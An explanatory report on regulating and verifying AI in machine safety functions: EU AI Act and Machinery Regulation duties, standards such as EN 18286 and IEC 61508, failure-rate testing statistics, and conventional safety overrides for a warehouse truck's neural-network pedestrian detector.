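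The move may remove the duties that Article 26 of the AI Act places on companies that use a high-risk system rather than make it. These companies must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and inform workers before using it in the workplace. The delegated act does not have to reflect Article 26, and the Machinery Regulation is about making and selling machines. The warehouse company would therefore seem to lose duties that it would have had from August 2028 under the old arrangement. Older EU workplace law still requires employers to provide safe equipment and consult workers about new technology, but it was not written with neural networks in mind.

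### What the Machinery Regulation requires from January 2027

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the move, claiming in Social Europe that the Machinery Regulation "contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations". It gives the example of a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault.

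The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It does contain duties written for machines that learn, although they are less extensive than the AI Act's:

| Subject | Machinery Regulation | AI Act requirement still to be added |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Compulsory for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning | None on this point |
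| Limits | Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Tested and declared levels of accuracy and robustness |
| Records | The machine must record data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year | Logs designed to support monitoring and the tracing of risks |
| Training data | Where sensor data controls safety, the technical file describes the data and the testing | Quality criteria for the data, including gaps and bias |
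| Quality management | No general duty | A documented system covering the whole life of the AI |
| Incidents | The manufacturer must act and inform authorities if a product presents a risk | Reports of serious incidents within set deadlines |

The regulation also requires that people be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe. The machine's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as its behaviour evolves. Autonomous mobile machines must either work in an enclosed zone or be able to detect people and obstacles around them.

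The regulation does have duties specific to AI, so the ETUC is wrong if it means there are none, but it is right that they are not equivalent. The rows on training data and quality management show the largest gaps. The forklift in the ETUC's example would probably have to record the brake's decisions, at least if the system counts as self-evolving. But the record exists to show conformity when a national authority asks for it, so neither the driver nor the safety representative would have a right to see it under this rule.

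The AI Act's obligations for safety components in machinery had not started to apply, although the ETUC also writes that they "no longer apply". Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the postponement would have delayed them until August 2028. The move to Section B adds the risk that the Commission could write weaker requirements or miss the date. The ETUC makes this point too, and it is the stronger part of its case.

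The unions also worry that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could leave systems like the forklift brake outside the high-risk class. Under the current definition, a brake that exists to prevent collisions meets the purpose test. A more immediate problem may be that the Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", which could also let such systems avoid that class.

"Self-evolving" could mean that a network keeps learning after the sale, or only that its behaviour came from learning. The truck's detector learned from images before delivery and stays fixed until the supplier issues a new version. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" suggests that the term excludes a fixed network. But the recitals justify outside assessment partly by the opacity of such systems and their dependence on data, and a fixed network is just as opaque.

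If a fixed network counts as self-evolving, an independent assessor must examine the detector. If it doesn't, the need for an outside assessor depends largely on who sells the detector. A device for detecting people that a supplier sells separately is on another list in the regulation, and its maker can avoid an outside assessor only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP notes that no such standards on AI are available yet for machinery. But a truck maker that builds the detector into its own trucks might be able to assess it alone.

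This would also affect classification under the AI Act, because a system in a product that needs no outside assessment is not high-risk. The delegated act covers only high-risk systems, so on the narrow reading, a fixed pedestrian detector built by the truck maker itself could be exempt from both the outside assessment in 2027 and the new requirements in 2028. The Commission could prevent this by defining "self-evolving" in guidance.

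### The first harmonised standard for the AI Act

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, before the text of the AI Act was final. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

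In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked for a small group of experts already working on the standards to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would then go to the larger working groups for final comments, then to a public enquiry open to national bodies and others. If the enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual formal vote. They would address any enquiry comments in the standard's next version.

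This saves time, but if a reviewer finds a weakness during the enquiry, companies may still have to use the flawed text until a revision appears. CEN and CENELEC called the measures temporary and stressed that the enquiry stayed open to everyone. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

By 21 October 2026, one of the standards the Commission had requested, EN 18286 on quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research. EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which applied from 14 October. Companies could use the standard for about three months before it gave them a presumption of conformity, which began about three years and five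 months after the Commission's request.

EN 18286 is more modest in scope than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests with the words "This standard changes everything." It specifies how an organisation that provides AI systems should set up and maintain a quality management system, including governance, documentation and life-cycle control. It applies to every sector, from hiring software to infrastructure.

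Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. The presumption does not extend to other articles, which require risk management, suitable training data, accuracy and robustness. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission limited any such presumption to the requirements that a standard, or part of one, covers.

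If the supplier of the trucks' pedestrian detector has a sound quality system, it should have a procedure for testing the detector's network, someone responsible for the results, and a record of each version. But EN 18286 does not set the share of pedestrians that the network may miss, or the lighting in which the supplier must test it. A supplier could follow the standard carefully and still sell a poor detector, although its own records ought to reveal the problem.

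EN 18286, which covers quality management, currently has limited legal value for machinery. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards. But these give a presumption of conformity only for requirements in the Machinery Regulation, which will have no general duty of quality management until the delegated act adds one. The ETUC similarly argues that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

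Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average development time for all European standards from about six years to four. Under the proposal, companies could also use some intermediate results to show conformity before a standard is finished, and other standards organisations could help in urgent or highly specialised cases. Parliament and the Council must still agree. EN 18286 took less than four years from the Commission's request, so the new average would not by itself have made it faster.

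Developing standards quickly has also brought complaints about openness. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A more open process could take longer, but it might also attract reviewers who know how the machines are used.

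### Aircraft, cars and laboratories

Aviation regulators must approve an aircraft design before it can carry passengers, so the lack of a method for approving neural networks can keep them out of these aircraft altogether. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been working since 2019 on a joint process standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in late 2025.

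The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They covered the lower levels of handover, where a system assists a person or works in a team with one, and left more independent systems for later. This cautious order may suit cockpits, where trained people are already present, better than warehouses.

Aviation, like machinery, is in Section B of the AI Act's annex. The Omnibus amended seven articles of the EU's main aviation law so that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules about AI safety components. Unlike the machinery amendment, this one sets no date by which the new rules must apply.

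The car industry has a more complete set of documents. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO can publish a PAS (publicly available specification) faster than a full standard, but must replace or withdraw it within six years.

Binding rules for cars come partly from the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, allows countries to approve cars that keep their own lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It sets performance requirements for this narrow task, including when the car must brake and when it must hand back control. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relied more on a manufacturer's safety case, audits of its safety management, and monitoring of vehicles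 on the road. Regulators can write detailed tests for lane keeping, but a system that drives through a city meets too many situations for a fixed list of tests to cover.

These product rules mostly don't cover the work of AI laboratories. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market, so a laboratory can let an agent choose its experiments without meeting the high-risk requirements. Companies that sell general-purpose models have duties under the Act, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards for these duties. It refers companies to a voluntary code of practice. European Parliament Research points out that this code cannot give them a presumption of conformity.

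### American workplaces

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers rather than machine makers. It has no standard specifically for AI or robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines, and on the "general duty clause" of a 1970 law. The clause requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

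The clause already covers a truck controlled by a neural network, so OSHA can apply it without waiting for a definition of AI or for a committee to agree on a test method. OSHA must show that the hazard was recognised. A collision with a warehouse truck clearly is a recognised hazard, but it would be harder to show that a particular weakness in a network was one, especially if nobody had found it before the accident.

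OSHA's rule on industrial trucks is largely about vehicles with drivers, and much of it concerns driver training. For driverless trucks, companies can turn to voluntary standards, the American ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 and the international ISO 3691-4, which was last revised in 2023. Both deal with detecting people in a truck's path, and ISO 3691-4 also sets a grade of dependability for the detection system. Its approach suits conventional sensors such as safety laser scanners, which measure whether something is there, but the standard does not explain how to show that a trained network will recognise a person.

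### The rules applied to the truck's brake

The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current; third edition due in early 2027 | Life cycle and dependability of safety functions | How to specify or verify a trained network |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024; information only | Risks and methods for AI in or around safety functions | Requirements |
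| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 at committee draft in April 2026 | Planned requirements, guidance and examples | A final text for Part 3 |
| EU AI Act | Duties for AI in products from 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in Section A products | Most duties for machinery, cars and aircraft |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Machine safety, with some duties for self-evolving systems | A definition of "self-evolving"; quality criteria for training data |
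| Delegated act on machinery | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for makers of high-risk machinery | Duties of the companies that use the machines |
| EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 | The AI provider's quality management | The performance of any particular network |
| ARP6983/ED-324 and EASA's proposal | Both drafts in late 2025 | Machine learning in aviation | Everything outside aviation |
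| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Warehouse trucks |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since January 2021 | Automated lane keeping on motorways | Other kinds of driving |
| OSHA's general duty clause | In force since the 1970s | Recognised serious hazards to employees | Any test specific to AI |
| ISO 3691-4 | Revised in 2023 | Driverless industrial trucks, including detection of people | How to show that a network detects them |

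Suppose the warehouse company is in the EU and orders its trucks for delivery in March 2027. The Machinery Regulation will apply, and the emergency brake will clearly be a safety function. The truck maker has to assess the risk of hitting someone, reduce it and document the result. Whether an outside body also examines the detector may depend on who built it and on what "self-evolving" means. The company should therefore ask the maker which assessment it used and why.

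If the maker offers a certificate for EN 18286, the company learns something about how the maker is organised. A certificate to IEC 61508 could provide more information about the brake, but the company has to check which parts it covers. It might cover the motor, wiring and fixed program but leave out the network, which is the part most likely to miss a pedestrian.

If they count as high-risk, trucks delivered after 2 August 2028 should come with better evidence about training data and a system for reporting serious incidents. For the March 2027 trucks, the company can require the same things in the purchase contract. It can ask for a description of the training images, test results from aisles like its own, and notice before the maker installs a retrained network. It can also use TR 5469 as a list of questions for the maker's engineers. The contract will also need to state how often the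 brake may fail to respond to a pedestrian, a figure the company will have to work out itself.

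## Setting a failure target and working out how much testing it needs

The warehouse company can use the amount of harm it is prepared to tolerate to work out how often the emergency brake may fail to engage for a pedestrian. To show by testing alone that the trucks meet that limit, the whole fleet could have to run for years without a failure.

### From tolerable harm to a target

A risk assessment compares the harm people would suffer without a safety function to the harm the company will tolerate. The safety function has to remove the difference.

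Suppose each truck has to brake for a pedestrian once every 100 hours. The fleet works 400,000 hours a year, so this happens 4,000 times a year. If the trucks never braked, perhaps 1 in 20 of these encounters would end in a serious injury, because most people would jump clear or be only bruised. That would mean 200 serious injuries a year, or 10,000 in 50 years. If the company will tolerate one serious injury in 50 years, the trucks can fail to brake for at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000.

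With one encounter every 100 hours, 10,000 encounters take a million hours, so the target is less than one dangerous failure per million truck-hours. A fleet exactly at the limit would fail to detect a pedestrian about every two and a half years, usually without seriously hurting anyone.

The weakest figure in this calculation is the one in 20, which is a guess about how people react. If one missed pedestrian in five were badly hurt, the target would have to be four times stricter. IEC 61508 also lets a company assess risk using categories such as "remote" and "critical", but the company needs a numerical target to work out how much testing to do.

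### The SIL bands

The failure rates that IEC 61508 sets for each SIL depend on whether the safety function is needed more than once a year.

| SIL | Needed more than once a year: dangerous failures per hour | Needed once a year or less: chance of failure each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
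| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Each truck works 2,000 hours a year and so needs its brake about 20 times, which puts it in the middle column, at the lenient end of SIL 2. An engineer who looked up "fewer than 1 in 10,000" in the right-hand column would get SIL 4 by mistake. That column is for devices needed about once a year, which would take 10,000 years to be needed in 10,000 emergencies, while a truck's brake would be needed in that many over 500 years of work.

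Machine builders often use another standard, ISO 13849-1, which has five performance levels from a to e. Level d covers the same failure rates as SIL 2.

The target applies to the whole safety function, so the camera, the computer, the network and the brake share it. If the hardware accounts for half of the allowed failures, the network may cause only one dangerous failure in 2 million hours. The calculations below assign all of the allowed failures to the network, so they understate the testing it needs.

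### The rule of three

Suppose the brake misses a pedestrian with probability p, and that each encounter is independent of the others. The probability of n encounters in a row without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To find a 95 percent upper bound on p, an engineer looks for the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

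p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 100 encounters without a miss, for example, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3 percent. If the true rate were higher, that result would have been unlikely. The true rate could also be far lower. The same formula works for hours of operation if failures occur at a steady average rate.

The 3 comes from choosing 95 percent confidence. At 99 percent it becomes 4.6, and at 50 percent about 0.7. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, note that the car industry sometimes uses 50 percent for vehicle components. A supplier that reports a failure rate without its confidence level has therefore left out important information.

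### Testing the trucks

For a target of one failure per million hours, the company needs 3 million hours without a failure. At 400,000 hours a year, that takes the fleet 7.5 years.

Counting encounters gives the same answer. To show that the brake misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 encounters without a miss, which also takes 7.5 years at 4,000 encounters a year. The two counts agree because there is one encounter for every 100 hours of work. Both figures appear in the tables of *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

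After one clean year, the company could claim only that the rate is below 7.5 failures per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives another reason a clean record proves little. It calculates that if a program has run for some period without failing, such as a year, someone with no prior opinion of it should expect an even chance of failure in the next period of the same length.

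An assessor might ask for even more testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table of test hours from IEC 61508. The table lists 30 million hours for SIL 2 because it uses the strict end of the band, and the fleet would need 75 years to complete them.

A good network can also fail the test. A network that misses one pedestrian every 2 million hours on average is twice as good as the target requires, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3 million hours without a miss. A network ten times better than the target has a 74 percent chance. So a supplier should not accept this test unless it believes its network is much better than the contract requires.

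The company can shorten the wait by pooling records. A supplier with ten similar fleets would collect 3 million hours in nine months, provided that the other warehouses are like the company's. The company could also stage encounters instead of waiting for them. At 100 a day, it would finish 30,000 in 300 days.

Butler and Finelli (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*) show how much this can help when a system seldom has to act and each test is quick. But 30,000 encounters with the same dummy on a rail would mainly show that the network can recognise the dummy. Simulation has a similar weakness. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests practical, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but engineers then have to ask whether they can trust the simulator and the program that checks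 the results.

### After one missed pedestrian

If one failure occurs in n hours of testing, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.74/n. If the fleet misses one pedestrian in 3 million hours, the bound is about 1.6 failures per million hours, and the company has not shown that it meets its target.

| Missed pedestrians | Hours needed to show fewer than one per million | Time for the fleet |
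|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 11.9 years |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 15.7 years |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 19.4 years |

Before the test begins, the company should decide how many failures it will allow. If it plans for none but extends the test to 4.7 million hours after seeing one, the chance that a network exactly at the limit will pass rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. Each further extension raises it again.

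The table also assumes that nobody repairs the fault. After a real miss, the supplier would want to add similar images to the training data and retrain the network. Daniels and Tudor point out that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, so the count normally restarts at zero. How much of the old evidence a company can keep after an update is a matter for change control.

### What the calculation assumes

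The rule of three is only as good as the conditions behind it, and a busy warehouse can break all of them.

| Assumption | How the trucks could break it |
|---|---|
| Encounters are independent | The same worker crosses the same dim aisle every evening in the same dark coat |
| Conditions stay the same | Staff get new uniforms, or the company rearranges the racks |
| The network stays the same | The supplier installs a retrained version |
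| Someone records every failure | A missed pedestrian steps aside and tells nobody |

Independence fails easily because all 200 trucks use the same network. If the network cannot recognise a person in a dark coat, every truck will miss that person, and if nobody wears such a coat during the test, every truck will pass. Daniels and Tudor make a similar point about time with a program that mishandles 29 February. If the program had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then failed on 29 February 2020.

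Ladkin and Littlewood interpret unchanged conditions strictly. The inputs a program meets in future must have the same distribution as those in its records, and a similar distribution is not good enough. In one of their examples, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working as intended when the assessors switched on a jammer. The developers of a neural network know even less about what it depends on, as shown by the bear detector that relied on snow.

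No warehouse stays the same for 7.5 years, so on a strict reading the trucks could never pass. A more practical approach is to state the test conditions as operating limits and treat 3/n as the lowest failure rate the company can claim within them.

Unrecorded failures are perhaps the easiest problem to overlook. When a truck passes close to someone without braking, it may cause no injury or damage, and nobody may report it. If staff report only half of these failures, 3 million hours with no reported failures support an upper bound of two failures per million hours, twice the target. The company could have people review video from the trucks, or use a second sensor to log everyone who comes near, but it has to arrange this before it starts counting hours.

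### Why 99.9 percent accuracy is not a failure rate

A supplier might offer a benchmark score instead of field data. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled images, and a network with 99.9 percent accuracy labels 999 in every 1,000 of them correctly. The company can't work out from this score how often the network would miss a pedestrian. Even if the rate were 1 in 1,000, the fleet would miss four people a year, ten times the target.

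Accuracy combines missed pedestrians and false detections in one figure. If only one image in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, a network that never detects anyone is 99.9 percent accurate. A network that finds every pedestrian but falsely detects one in 0.1 percent of empty images has about the same accuracy. On a truck whose camera takes ten images a second, the second network would produce about 36 false detections an hour.

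The benchmark also gives a miss rate per image, but the target is set per encounter. During the one second the truck has to react, the network gets about ten images of the same person. If its errors were independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten would be 1 in 10^30. That figure is not credible, because someone crouching behind a half-wrapped pallet is hard to recognise in every one of those images. The miss rate per encounter therefore depends on how strongly the errors are correlated, which the benchmark does not measure.

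Finally, the images may come from well-lit streets, while the trucks work in aisles. The company should therefore ask its supplier for test results that give the number of encounters, the number missed, and the conditions at the time.

### Whether a perception error can have a rate

Many safety engineers would object that the calculation so far treats a missed pedestrian as a random event. IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures, which happen when parts wear out or break, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification or design. Engineers calculate a rate for hardware failures, but they deal with design faults mainly by following a careful process. A network that misses a person because of its training has a design fault in this sense, and it will normally make the same mistake if given exactly the same image again.

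According to Ladkin and Littlewood, a program takes on the SIL of the safety function it serves, and with it a required failure rate, but the standard does not require anyone to show that the program achieves that rate. It recommends development methods instead. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of the standard still did not agree on how reliable software developed with those methods is.

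Daniels and Tudor think that engineers should not assign software a failure rate. Software does not corrode or suffer fatigue, and they argue that statistical methods borrowed from hardware lead to overconfidence. In their example, a program with a counter that overflows works correctly 65,535 times and then fails on the next run, so its past record does not predict the failure. The aviation software standard DO-178C similarly does not allow engineers to derive failure rates from its software levels.

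Butler and Finelli are among the best-known critics of reliability testing for software, but they accept that software failures have a random element. A program responds to each input in a fixed way, but the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the errors do too. In the warehouse, the network's response to a dark coat in a dim aisle may be fixed, but nobody knows when someone will next wear one there.

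Two replies to Daniels and Tudor appeared in the same journal. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) says that their examples break the conditions for using the model they criticise. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) call the neglect of dates such as 29 February a textbook sampling mistake. They also describe how engineers at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station eventually used statistical testing to demonstrate, with high confidence, that its software-based protection system met its target of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. The target was modest partly because a second, hard-wired system backed up the software.

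The critics are right that a warehouse satisfies the assumptions less well than a reactor protection system does. However, the usual alternative is to trust the development process, and the established processes were not designed for trained networks. A company that refuses to give the pedestrian detector a failure rate has little else to judge it by. If the company states a rate per encounter, with its confidence level and operating limits, it can at least see how uncertain it is about the detector's reliability.

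*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying the reliability of ordinary software matters when a company has to show that it has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable, and that this can be done in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore does not expect standards to require it, because it is unlikely to be practical in every case. A company that only follows the standard can therefore miss a chance to reduce risk.

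### Where testing stops being practical

Butler and Finelli worked at NASA on systems whose failure could destroy an aircraft. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers could expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure.

Finding and repairing faults during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to project how long testers would need to find the last fault that kept each program from meeting that requirement, and the shortest estimate was 45,000 years.

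Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows the same difficulty at more ordinary levels. In tests of a command and control system, they estimated the average time to the next failure after each repair. The total test time was 22 times the estimate at that point by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Common faults tend to appear early, and the rare ones that remain take longer to find and contribute less to the failure rate. The same is probably true of a pedestrian detector. Its developers will quickly find out if it misses people standing in the open, but they may wait years to see someone kneeling in a position it cannot recognise.

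A developer's good record gives only limited assurance that its next product will meet its failure target. If a company used the same method on ten earlier products and all met their targets, someone who started with no opinion should give the eleventh a 92 percent chance of meeting its target. That figure comes from a formula in the same paper, (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n attempts. The formula applies only if the new product is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful when the new one contains a neural network and the others did not.

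The failure rate below which testing becomes useless depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford, so Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits that other writers have attributed to them. On Butler and Finelli's scale, rates between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10 million count as "moderate reliability". The trucks' target is in this range, so testing is slow and expensive but possible. A conventional safety system alongside the network could also let the company set a more lenient target for the network.

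### The evidence from driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Google's test cars had driven only 1.3 million miles by then.

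The 2025 Waymo study covered 56.7 million miles. Driverless cars have driven far more since, but the study's mileage is too small to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the American average, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over that distance. A fleet no safer than the average driver would therefore have had a better than even chance of causing none, so even a record of zero deaths would not show that Waymo's cars were safer.

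At the rate Kalra and Paddock use, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 44 injuries over the same distance. That is enough for a large difference to show clearly, so Waymo's researchers could report a result for injuries. Kalra and Paddock had already estimated that a few million miles without failure would be enough to assess injury and crash rates.

The choice of human drivers for comparison matters as much as the mileage. The national average includes motorcycles, motorways and drivers at their worst, while Waymo chooses where its cars go. In a mailing-list post from December 2025, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has written two books on the safety of self-driving vehicles, warns against comparing low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk conditions. He also warns against counting only paid insurance claims or crashes that were mostly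 the vehicle's fault (Koopman, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

Koopman adds that an overall rate can hide increased risk in particular places or for particular people. A warehouse could meet its target of one missed pedestrian per million hours even if nearly all the misses happened in one badly lit corner. The staff who work there would have good reason to reject the average, so the company should count encounters and misses separately for each part of the site.

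Most of Waymo's miles came from a service already open to the public, so Waymo gathered most of its evidence after it had decided to remove the driver. Unless it stages its tests, the warehouse company would be in the same position, because its 30,000 encounters would be with its own staff.

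## Limiting the neural network with a conventional safety system

The warehouse company could need years of testing to show that its pedestrian detector meets the target. It can avoid much of that work if a simpler system stops the truck when the network is wrong. A conventional safety system is a protective device or controller with fixed logic written by engineers and no trained component, such as the one that stops the rotating blade when its cover lifts.

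The company can therefore let the network run the truck with a conventional safety system that can override it, much as ENEOS kept its interlocks when it handed over control of the valves. Or it can have the network perform the safety function itself, as the pedestrian detector does now.

*A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) describes keeping machine learning out of safety-relevant tasks as the traditional best practice. According to *AI at work* (2021), a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI still referred only to classic safety functions for safety-critical tasks, giving the example of a light barrier, which stops a machine when something interrupts a beam. The newer TR 5469 covers both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that limit AI, and so will part of its planned successor, according to BSI, the British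 standards body.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC sort uses of AI on two scales. The usage level describes what the AI has to do with the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the trucks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | Network that triggers the emergency brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | Network that reports a dirty sensor |
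| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | Program that writes code for the brake controller |
| B2 | Helps with development, without automated decisions | Program that suggests tests to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Network that slows the truck near people, with a separate device to stop it |
| D | Outside the safety function, and kept apart so that it has no effect on it | Network that reads pallet labels on a separate computer |

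The neural network that detects pedestrians is at level A1. If the company adds a safety laser scanner and connects it to the brake through a conventional controller, stopping the truck becomes the scanner's function. The network can still slow the truck for pedestrians, but it moves to level C because its mistakes affect how often the scanner has to act.

Level D is harder to reach than it looks, because even a network that only plans routes can affect safety. If it sends more trucks down a busy aisle, the scanners there will have to act more often.

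The other scale, the technology class, depends on how well engineers can check the AI. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify extra methods for the rest. For Class III, no known methods would be enough. ISO/IEC expect deep learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries they run on can be Class I.

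The two scales together show why a company would want to limit its network. At levels A1 to C, a Class II network must meet additional requirements, and ISO/IEC know of no adequate set of requirements for Class III. At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class, and the network may keep learning while in use. A company therefore has a recognised way to use a network that nobody can verify, provided the company can keep the network separate from the safety function.

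### From a safe region to a stop

The usual design for overriding a complex controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. The complex controller runs the equipment most of the time, but a switch hands control to a simple controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, when the equipment gets too close to danger. The safety argument depends on the simple controller and the switch, so nobody has to prove that the complex controller is correct. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI, similarly describes surrounding the model with safeguards, some of them conventional, that detect threats and then keep the application safe.

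Engineers start by defining the safe region, which for the truck could be every state in which it is not touching anyone. They also need a smaller region within it, made up of the states from which the brake can still prevent contact. A truck moving at full speed 10 cm from a person is in the safe region but outside the smaller one, because it is about to hit the person and cannot stop in time.

Next, they need a monitor that can tell whether the truck is in the smaller region. A scanner and a wheel sensor can measure distance and speed without information from the network. ISO/IEC also describe monitors that check whether the network's inputs are unlike its training data, or how confident the network is in its output. These can give an early warning, but classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. A monitor that measures the truck's distance and speed works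 whatever the cause of the network's mistake.

The third step is to choose what the machine does after the switch. A truck can brake and stay where it is, but that would not be safe for every machine. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* points out that a two-legged robot weighing up to 150 pounds falls over when it loses power, possibly onto someone. Such a machine needs a simple controller that can lower it safely. The engineers also have to decide when the network may take control again. The Cruise accident showed that moving after a stop is a separate decision from stopping. For a truck that has just stopped for a person, a fixed rule could require a clear path for several seconds.

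Finally, the engineers have to prove that the switch comes in time. If the truck travels at speed v, takes time t to start braking and then slows down at a steady rate a, its stopping distance is:

vt + v²/(2a)

A truck moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in the 0.3 seconds that the scanner, controller and brake take to respond. If it then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 1 metre to stop, for a total of 1.6 metres.

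| Conditions | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, dry floor | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 1.6 m |
| 2 m/s, slippery floor that halves the braking | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 2.6 m |
| 3 m/s, dry floor | 0.9 m | 2.25 m | 3.15 m |

The company might add 0.4 metres for measurement errors and worn brakes, and set the scanner to trigger the brake when anything comes within 2 metres. That distance is enough on a dry floor, but on the slippery floor the truck would still be moving at about 1.1 metres per second when it reached a person standing 2 metres away. The proof therefore holds only for the floors, loads and speeds within the company's operating limits. The truck also needs a separate conventional controller to enforce the speed limit, because the network might otherwise drive at 3 metres per second.

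People may also be walking towards the truck. The truck takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and in that time someone walking at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that machine designers commonly assume, covers about 2.1 metres. The scanner would therefore have to act when the person is 3.7 metres away. But someone can step out from behind a rack only 3 metres ahead, so no scanner setting is enough when the truck is travelling at 2 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the same calculation gives about 1.8 metres, so the company could make the trucks slow down near the ends of racks.

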